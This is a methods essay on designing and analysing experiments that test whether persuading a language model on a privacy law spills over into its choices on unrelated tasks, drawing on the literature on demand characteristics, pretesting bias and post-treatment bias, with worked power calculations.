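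Comparing endorsements with arguments tests whether the kind of persuasion matters. Researchers first test the messages on separate copies of the model and adjust them until arguments and endorsements change its stance by the same amount, for example from 50 to 70 percent support. If arguments then affect the choice of pages more, a larger change in stance can't be the reason. Researchers also pad the endorsements with description to match the length of the arguments, which addresses Kruglanski and Thompson's objection that experimenters compared short cues with long arguments.

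Persuading in both directions separates the effect of a position from the effect of having read any argument at all. Suppose the model picks 5.0 government pages on average after the neutral conversation, 5.6 after arguments for the law and 5.2 after arguments against it. Then:

- effect of the position = (5.6 − 5.2) / 2 = 0.2 pages
- effect of reading an argument = (5.6 + 5.2) / 2 − 5.0 = 0.4 pages

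If the test had included only the arguments in favor, a researcher would have attributed the whole 0.6-page effect to the new stance, although two thirds of it came from reading any argument at all.

This calculation assumes that being argued with has the same effect in both directions, which may not be true if the model starts out firmly on one side. Jeong and colleagues always argued against the position the model had first chosen, so they could not compare randomly assigned directions. A better test would use a law on which the model is divided, assign the direction at random, and repeat the process with other laws. If the arguments in favor mention government more often, the word itself could draw the model toward government pages, so both sides should mention regulators and companies equally often.

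### From the same topic to an unrelated one

If a test used only the diabetes task and nothing changed, the result would be hard to interpret, since the persuasion might not have affected any behavior. The researchers therefore also test other copies of the model on tasks that vary in how closely they relate to the privacy law. Each task involves ten choices, because Weigel and Newman's results suggest that a general attitude predicts a set of acts better than a single act.

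| Distance from the law | Task | Prediction for a model persuaded to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Same law | Advise a legislator on ten amendments | Backs more amendments that strengthen the law |
| Same subject | Choose ten default settings for an app | Picks more settings that protect privacy |
| Related subject | Advise on ten rules for other industries, such as food labeling | Backs more rules |
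| Unrelated, with a possible link | Choose pages for the diabetes report | Picks more government pages, but the effect is small |
| Unrelated, with no apparent link | Choose between two correct versions of ten lines of code | No difference |

Each run includes only one of these tasks. In surveys, people usually answer all the questions in turn, so their answers about one topic can affect their answers about the next. With a model, researchers can avoid this by giving each task in a new copy of the conversation.

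If persuasion changes advice on the law but nothing else, it worked but did not carry over. If the effect shrinks from one task to the next, that would resemble Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's finding that attitudes closer to the target changed more. A difference between the two directions in the coding task would suggest a problem with the test, probably an accidental effect of the wording.

### When participants guess the purpose

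Participants try to work out what an experiment is for. In *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, Orne (1962) gave the name "demand characteristics" to all the cues that suggest the hypothesis to participants, from campus rumors to the procedure itself. He argued that most volunteers want the study to succeed and tend, often without realizing it, to behave as the hypothesis predicts.

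Orne's informal trials, with three or four people in each group, show how cooperative volunteers can be. When asked to do five push-ups, acquaintances who had agreed to do a favor typically replied "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment replied "Where?" In another trial, people received about 2,000 sheets of random numbers, with 224 additions to do on each, and were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

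A later experiment by Orne and Karl Scheibe tested whether cues alone could produce the effects of sensory deprivation. People sat for four hours in a well-lit room with ice water and a sandwich. One group had first signed alarming release forms and been shown a red panic button, as in actual deprivation studies. The other group was told that they were controls. On 13 of 14 measures, the groups differed in the direction expected from sensory deprivation. The study was small, and only six of the differences were significant at a lenient 10 percent level, but a combined test gave p = .001.

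Language models have a comparable reason to cooperate, because developers train them to be helpful. If a user spends several turns defending regulation, the model may pick government pages to suit that user's apparent preference. This would be a real change in behavior and could matter in practice, but it would come from deference to the user, not from a new stance of the model's own. To tell the two apart, researchers can have a different user request the diabetes report in half the runs. If the effect disappears when the user changes, deference is the likelier explanation.

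Psychologists often hide the link between a message and a later measure by presenting them as two unrelated studies, perhaps with different experimenters and forms. The diet experiment used this method before asking students about overweight people. Researchers can disguise the link for a model in a similar way by changing the user, the format and the stated project. But the disguise is weaker because the whole conversation stays in the context window, and deleting the earlier part would also remove the persuasion. A model may also recognize the setup if its training data included papers about such experiments.

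Another option is to hide the persuasion in ordinary work. Campbell and Stanley, in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, praise a 1958 study in which 74 teachers rolled a die to decide which students would get written comments on their regular exams. Apparently, none of the 2,139 students knew about the experiment. Similarly, researchers could ask a model to proofread an opinion piece about the privacy law, although the model may not respond to the argument while proofreading as it would in a debate.

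Laney, Kaasa and colleagues (2007), in *The Red Herring technique*, studied whether false feedback could plant memories of childhood experiences with food. Because critics suspected that participants were just playing along, the researchers added strong hints of a different hidden purpose to the usual cover story, so that participants would suspect that purpose instead of the real one. A test of carryover could include a hint that it is about writing style. The hint has to appear in every condition, because it is also text in the context window and might affect the task.

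### Checking what the model could have guessed

Researchers can ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about, but Orne warned that neither side wants the true answer, because participants know that guessing correctly may spoil their data and the experimenter wants to keep it. Participants may also work out the hypothesis only afterwards, from their own behavior. Orne suggested describing the whole procedure to people who don't go through it, and asking them what it is meant to show and how they would have responded.

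Checking for demand characteristics is easier with models than with people. A researcher can show the materials to a fresh copy, ask it to guess the hypothesis, and then discard it, without affecting the copies in the real test. Other copies can serve as what Orne called simulating subjects. They read the neutral conversation, and the researcher then tells them to choose pages as if someone had persuaded them to support the law. If they pick more government pages, as the persuaded copies did, demand characteristics could explain the result. They needn't be the true explanation, because a model may be able to predict an effect that would occur even without guessing the hypothesis.

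Whoever grades the work should not know which condition it came from. In Orne's studies of hypnosis, the experimenter did not know who was hypnotized and who was pretending. The score in the diabetes task is a simple count, but if another model grades the quality of the finished report, it should see only the report, not the conversation before it.

### Asking for the stance first

Asking the model for its stance on the privacy law both before and after persuading it may affect its second answer. Orne noted that giving the same test before and after a treatment suggests to participants that the experimenter expects a change. The first test can also alter how people take in the message. Campbell and Stanley imagine an audience that answers 100 questions about anti-Semitism before watching a film against prejudice. Without the questions, some viewers might have enjoyed the film's love story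 and missed its message about prejudice.

Richard Solomon's four-group design, published in 1949, measures this effect. Half the participants in each condition answer the first question and half don't. With invented scores for the diabetes task, it looks like this:

| | Persuaded to support the law | Neutral conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for a stance first | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
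| Not asked | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Here the first question adds 0.4 pages to the apparent effect of persuasion, more than doubling it. A researcher who always asked this question would report an effect of 0.7 pages and would not know that it is only 0.3 pages in conversations where nobody asks.

In the few studies of people that Campbell and Stanley could find, asking questions beforehand either didn't make persuasion more effective or made it less effective. Hovland and his colleagues, for example, suspected that it made army films less persuasive. Models may differ, because their first answer stays in the context window word for word. The design needs many runs, because detecting a gap between two differences takes about four times as many runs as detecting a single difference of the same size.

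Researchers can measure a stance with fewer resources by copying the conversation. Just before the task, they make several copies and ask for the model's stance in each, while the original continues straight to the diabetes report. The answers show how likely a model with that history is to support the law, and the question never appears in the original conversation. The four-group design is still worth using when researchers want to measure the effect of asking, for example to compare their results with those of Jeong and colleagues, who asked every time.

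Political scientists face the same problem when they study who responds most to a message. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, discuss an experiment in Kenya on whether a candidate who talked about land rights appealed more to people who felt insecure about their own land. Asking people about their land before the speech could change how they heard the speech, by bringing the subject to mind, and hearing the speech first could change their answers. The experimenters asked 188 people before the speech and 187 after. Blackwell and colleagues show that even splitting the timing this way reveals little about who responds most unless researchers also make assumptions about how the timing affects people. Researchers testing a language model can largely avoid this problem by questioning a copy of the model before the persuasion,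 which doesn't affect the run itself.

### Why not compare persuaded with unpersuaded runs?

Once the results are in, it is tempting to look only at runs in which the persuasion worked. But random assignment makes the six conditions comparable, not the runs that ended up persuaded and the runs that didn't. Suppose that 200 runs get arguments for the law, and that persuasion has no effect at all on the choice of pages. In half the runs, the model's first reply happens to be deferential, and in the other half it happens to be skeptical:

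| First reply | Persuaded | Not persuaded | Government pages, persuaded or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferential | 80 | 20 | 6 |
| Skeptical | 30 | 70 | 4 |

The persuaded runs average (80 × 6 + 30 × 4) / 110 = 5.5 government pages, and the unpersuaded runs average 4.4. This difference arises only because deferential runs are both easier to persuade and more likely to choose official sources, but it looks like the predicted effect. The average over all 200 runs is 5.0, the same as in the neutral condition. Researchers could adjust for the tone of the first reply if they thought to measure it, but not for differences they haven't noticed.

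*How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2021) demonstrates the problem with 1,182 Americans who read about a state judge. Some also learned that Donald Trump had named the judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. Learning this lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.21 points on a four-point scale. But it seemed to raise support by 0.26 points among people who felt ideologically close to the judge and lower it by 0.46 points among the rest.

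Hearing about Trump made people see the judge as more conservative, which changed who felt close, so neither of the last two figures is a sound estimate. In the group that felt close, people who had heard about Trump were about one point more conservative on a seven-point scale than people who hadn't, so the comparison was partly between conservatives and centrists. Montgomery and colleagues found that almost half of 75 experimental studies in three leading political science journals had adjusted for, or selected on, something the treatment could have affected.

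Dropping runs that refuse the task or crash can bias the comparison in the same way. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials received emailed questions from people with Latino or non-Latino white names. The officials answered 64.8 percent of the emails from Latino names and 70.5 percent of the others. The experimenters then compared how friendly the replies were, but the officials who replied to Latino names may have been unusually friendly to begin with.

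Suppose 60 of 1,000 runs fail in the persuasive condition and 10 of 1,000 fail in the neutral one, and in each condition the model chooses a government page for one question in half of the remaining runs. If the failed runs could have gone either way, the true difference between conditions could be anywhere from −3.5 to +3.5 percentage points. That range is wide compared with the effects the test is meant to detect, so researchers should rerun crashes caused by software, report refusals as a separate result, and calculate these limits for any runs still missing.

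The basic remedy is to compare all the runs assigned to one condition with all those assigned to another, whether or not the model changed its stance. To estimate the effect on persuaded runs, statisticians sometimes divide this difference by the extra share of runs persuaded. If the persuasive conversation raises the score by 0.2 pages on average and support for the law by 20 percentage points, the estimate is 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 page per persuaded run. This estimate is valid only if the conversation affects the choice of pages solely by changing the model's stance, which is in doubt.

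### Did the stance cause the change?

Mediation analysis tries to separate the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate step, here the new stance, from the part that doesn't. The usual method adds the stance to a statistical model and looks at how much of the effect remains. Coppock and Green avoided it in their op-ed experiments because it assumes sequential ignorability, which means that the persuasion is as good as randomly assigned and that, within each condition, the resulting stance is too. Researchers can randomize the persuasion but not the stance, and the deferential runs above violate the assumption about the stance.

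John Bullock, Donald Green and Shang Ha warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010) that experiments alone can't remove some threats to mediation analysis. Researchers would need to change the stance at random without changing anything else that affects the task. Any text that changes a model's stance is also in its context window during the task, so it is hard to rule out that the text affects the task directly.

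A more modest approach varies the parts of the conversation at random. Some runs could include only the arguments, while others also have the model restate its new position or promise to apply it. If only the restatement affects the choice of pages, the model's own words probably matter more than the user's. The comparison of arguments and endorsements works the same way. Both methods compare randomly assigned groups, though neither isolates the stance completely.

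### How many runs?

The number of runs depends mostly on the size of the effect. For an effect of d standard deviations, an 80 percent chance of detection with a two-sided 5 percent test requires about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

independent runs per condition. Coppock and Green's op-eds changed their target attitudes by 0.42 standard deviations in the Mechanical Turk sample. Detecting an effect of that size takes 89 runs per condition. Detecting spillover one tenth as large, 0.042, takes 100 times as many, or about 8,900. For a choice the model makes half the time, 0.042 standard deviations is about 2 percentage points.

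The design can bring this number down considerably. If arguments for and against the law have equal and opposite effects, the gap between them is twice as large as the gap between either one and the neutral condition, so a quarter of the runs are enough. Combining ten choices into one score also helps, provided that persuasion affects them all about equally. If the choices correlate .15 with one another, the test needs only 23.5 percent as many runs:

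| Comparison | One choice | Ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive with neutral | 8,900 | 2,090 |
| For with against | 2,225 | 520 |

These figures are runs per condition. The direct effect of 0.42 comes from research on people, so researchers should replace it with the effect they find in a pilot study of the model. That effect may be much larger.

### Runs that share a text

The formula assumes independent runs, but 8,900 runs that all start with the same argument are not independent evidence about persuasion. If that argument contains an odd phrase that makes the model pick government pages, the phrase will affect every run. Campbell and Stanley describe the same mistake in research on schools. If experimenters assign whole classes to a teaching method but analyze the students as if they had assigned each one separately, they underestimate the role of chance.

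Let ρ be the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between texts, and m the number of runs per text. The required number of runs grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Even a ρ of .01 makes a large difference when m is large:

| Runs per text | Factor | Runs needed per condition | Different texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 8,900 | 8,900 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 9,700 | 970 |
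| 100 | 1.99 | 17,700 | 177 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 97,800 | 98 |

With fewer than 89 texts, no number of runs is enough. Five texts can never provide more information than 500 independent runs (5 / .01), which would reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.18 standard deviations. Another model can cheaply write a few hundred versions of each conversation. Researchers can then average the scores for each text and compare the averages, as Campbell and Stanley recommend doing with classes.

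The same applies to the law and the task. Jeong and colleagues ran each task 210 times, with the same claims and tasks in every condition, so differences in how long the tasks take cancel out. But the effect of persuasion may also differ between claims, and only using more claims can average that out. A test that uses a single privacy law therefore supports conclusions only about that law, however many runs it has.

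Researchers should also run trials from all the conditions in a random order, rather than finish one condition before starting the next. Otherwise an update to the model or its software halfway through could look like an effect of persuasion.

### Making a null result informative

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that carryover is absent. To argue that it is negligible, researchers first decide on the largest effect they would be willing to ignore, such as 0.042 standard deviations in either direction. They then calculate a 90 percent confidence interval and call the effect negligible only if the whole interval lies between −0.042 and 0.042. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5 percent level, one against a larger positive effect and one against a larger negative effect, and statisticians call it equivalence testing. These invented results show the possible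 outcomes:

| Runs per condition | Estimate | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.03 | Negligible |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | An effect, possibly too large to ignore |
| 40,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 | An effect, but negligible |

The first two rows have the same nonsignificant estimate, but only the second is evidence against carryover. If the true effect is zero, a test needs about 17.1 / d² runs per condition for an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is negligible, where d is the limit below which an effect counts as negligible. With a limit of 0.042, that is about 9,700 independent runs per condition, slightly more than it takes to detect an effect of that size.

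Coppock and Green's Mechanical Turk result would have met such a limit set at 10 percent of the direct effect, though they did not set one. The interval for their spillover ratio ran from −8.1 to 8.7 percent. They got an interval this narrow with 3,001 people by averaging 48 estimates, one for each pairing of an op-ed with a question outside its topic. Their elite sample would not have met the limit.

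Researchers also need to directly test the comparison they care about, not just compare each condition with the neutral one. Arguments for the law might have a statistically significant effect while arguments against it don't, even though the two effects are nearly the same size. Campbell and Stanley criticized a similar error in education research, where researchers tested each group's progress separately and never compared the groups.

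### Common pitfalls

| Problem in research on people | Form it takes with models | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers try to confirm the hypothesis | The model suits its work to the user who argued with it | Persuade in both directions; have another user assign the task |
| The first questionnaire changes how people take in the message | The model's first answer stays in its context window | Ask separate copies, or use the four-group design |
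| Participants see through the cover story | The whole conversation stays visible, and the model may recognize a test | Hide the persuasion in ordinary work; ask fresh copies to guess the hypothesis |
| The control message differs in more than persuasiveness | An argument about a law is compared with a recipe | Describe the same law neutrally, at the same length |
| One act stands in for a general tendency | One task, with one measure chosen afterwards | Use several choices per task and fix the prediction in advance |
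| Experimenters drop people who failed a check | Researchers compare persuaded with unpersuaded runs | Compare all runs as assigned |
| Some people never reply | Some runs refuse or crash | Report failures by condition and calculate the limits |
| Students in one class count as independent | Thousands of runs share a few texts or claims | Use many texts and claims, and analyze their averages |
| A small study finds no significant effect | A few hundred runs seem to rule out carryover | Set a limit for a negligible effect before the test |
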